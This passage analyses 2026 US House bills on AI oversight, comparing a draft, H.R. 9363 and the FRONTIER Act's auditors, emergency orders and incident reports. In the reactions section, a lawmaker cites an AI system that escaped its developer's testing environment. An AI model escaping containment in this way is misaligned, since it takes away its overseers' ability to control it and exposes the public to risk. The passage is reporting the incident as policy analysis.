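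H.R. 9341, the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, is the closest of the ten to agencies' own AI work. NIST would write voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare datasets for training AI models. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* adds that the bill includes pilot programs in strategic sectors, including biotechnology. Section 421 of the draft would have the White House science office choose 20 priority datasets. The two approaches could work together, with the White House choosing the datasets and NIST explaining how to prepare them.

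An agency that followed the guidelines would become a better supplier of data, but it wouldn't have to test the AI systems it uses or tell the public about them. The committee added a requirement that the guidelines be consistent with data privacy laws.

Two more bills overlap with work the Center might do. H.R. 8893 would have NIST support research and standards on detecting AI-generated content and tracing its origin, much like duty (K) in the draft. H.R. 9333 would create a voluntary program and a national database for reporting flaws in AI systems. If Congress passed all of these, NIST would gain many of the jobs that the draft gave the Center, though not necessarily through the Center.

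### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with the draft's other four backers. Scott Peters of California had supported the draft "so we could develop a better bill" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The new bill keeps the draft's licensed auditors, published risk plans and incident reports but covers fewer state laws.

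The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the Center no role. It moves nearly all of the jobs that sections 111 and 112 of the draft had given the Center's director to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The under secretary would license IVOs, receive reports and order extra assessments, and would also write the rules on risk plans, a job the draft had left to the commerce secretary. The commerce secretary alone would appoint the under secretary, although under secretaries usually need Senate confirmation, as NIST's director does.

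The under secretary could ask the Center to help judge whether an applicant's tests can find a model's dangerous abilities, since the Center already employs people who design such tests. But the bill doesn't require the under secretary to consult the Center, so Commerce could end up building a second technical staff.

The bill doesn't authorize a specific sum for that staff. Its only fees would cover the cost of registering large developers. The under secretary would have 180 days to issue the main rules, possibly with no new money.

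#### Which companies would need an IVO?

The draft required an IVO for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The new bill requires one only for "very large" frontier developers, those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same period, would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own risk plans. The auditor wouldn't need a license.

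Suppose a company earns $600 million a year and has spent $3 billion on AI in three years. Under the draft, a licensed IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, an ordinary auditor would check whether the company had kept its promises, even if it had promised very little. The under secretary's minimum requirements for risk plans would make such weak promises less of a problem.

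The bill corrects several of the draft's faults. Developers could face penalties for ignoring an order for an extra assessment or failing to respond to an IVO's urgent warning. They would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its license, so they wouldn't be breaking the law if no auditor was available yet. They would also have to publish redacted assessment reports. But IVOs would keep most of their immunity from lawsuits.

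#### Emergency orders

The draft gave nobody the power to stop a dangerous model, but Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but could overrule them.

Suppose an IVO concludes on March 1 that a model poses such a risk. It has to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. On March 5 the secretary serves a provisional order, without advance notice if the danger is too urgent. The developer has until March 15 to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from that request to decide. The provisional order ends no later than April 19. To continue the restrictions, the secretary has to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable on fresh findings. The developer can challenge the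 final order in court, but until that order is issued, it can challenge the provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Section 8 would also be the government's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for this purpose, though they could still use them for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

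#### How the two bills would fit together

If both bills passed, the Center would test models and the under secretary would regulate developers. Thomas had also proposed dividing the Center's work, but he wanted the regulator to take over the testing of unreleased models. Under the two bills, that testing could stay at NIST.

The separation could protect voluntary testing, but it could also keep officials from getting a warning they need. H.R. 9363 has a confidentiality clause much like the draft's. If the commerce secretary suspended a model because of what the Center found in a voluntary test, the developer could argue that the clause made the order illegal. The government might reply that the Center produced the finding itself, so the company hadn't "provided" it. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding an exception for emergency orders.

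The FRONTIER Act has no sunset, so the new audit system would be permanent, while H.R. 9363 would let the Center's legal basis expire after five years. It would make more sense to make the Center permanent and put the sunset on the audit system, which is untested.

### The missing GAO report

None of these bills includes a version of Section 122 of the draft. The FRONTIER Act requires a yearly GAO report, but on the market for IVOs: how many there are, whether they can meet demand, and whether they are independent of the AI industry. H.R. 9363 doesn't require any GAO report. The Science Committee's summaries of its ten bills mention only one GAO study, on liquid cooling for AI computing facilities, which Obernolte added to the data center bill.

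So the draft's study of cooling systems advanced, and its study of how agencies use AI did not.

This matters less because Congress can get the report without a new law. GAO often investigates subjects at the request of members of Congress. A committee chair could ask by letter for a review of agencies' AI use that covers wrong decisions and compliance with OMB's rules as well as adoption. That would be a better report than the one in section 122, though OMB might again decline to take part.

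A Senate bill from October comes closer to holding an agency accountable for the AI it uses. Vincent (2026) reported in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would have the defense secretary create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill concerns commercial frontier models that the Defense Department already uses. It would help the department supervise its suppliers, but it covers no other department.

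### Reactions

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders partly address that complaint.

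Some similar groups received the narrower bill more warmly. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, praised it for licensing competing auditors without writing a single testing method into law. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI risks and liked its flexibility. But the less Congress specifies in the statute, the more depends on the under secretary's ability to tell a good test from a bad one, which is the best argument for giving the Center a formal role.

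OpenAI supports key parts of the bill, according to a Politico report reposted in *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026). This support makes it harder for opponents to call the rules unworkable. But a large developer would also benefit from a bill that replaces overlapping state rules with one federal standard.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored the bill, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and said the bill was "not perfect" and "only the first step". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week, and argued that such incidents shouldn't stay secret. Under the bill, a developer that lost control of a frontier model would have 72 hours to report it to the under secretary, but the report would be confidential.

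### Where the bills stand

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was further behind, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows only its introduction and referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs Energy and Commerce, said on September 16 that a committee vote might not come until 2027 because "a bill of that magnitude needs work".

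The Senate has its own proposal for the Center in the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. The draft copied many of the Center's duties from this February bill. For either version to become law, the House and Senate would have to pass the same text.

The most plausible route this year is the annual defense authorization act, which Congress nearly always passes and which often carries unrelated bills. The 2020 AI law that section 102 would amend and the 2022 law that requires agencies' AI inventories were both passed as parts of separate defense acts. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the fiscal 2027 act and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Negotiators could add H.R. 9363 to the final text if leaders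 in both chambers agreed. The FRONTIER Act would be much harder to add because its main committee hasn't finished with it.

The White House's position also matters. The administration has supported codifying the Center, but Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on September 29 the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9363 fits that preference because it regulates nobody.

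Sponsors can reintroduce bills that lapse on January 3, but committees have to vote on them again. The CREATE AI Act, which would make a national computing resource for AI researchers permanent, shows how slow this can be. Lofgren said it was "ready for the finish line" in the last Congress, but it didn't pass. Obernolte took it over from a retired Democrat, and in June it was back in committee.

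Democrats take over the majority in January, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). Guthrie and Babin would then lose control of their committees' schedules. The change might help the FRONTIER Act, which has Democratic sponsors, but the new majority could also want stronger rules than Obernolte or Trump would accept. Chamber of Progress, the coalition in the article's title, hopes for more attention to consumer protection, which both the FRONTIER Act and H.R. 9363 largely leave out.

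The new Congress will also have to decide whether to renew the agency inventory requirement, which expires in February 2028. None of the bills that grew out of the draft would extend it.
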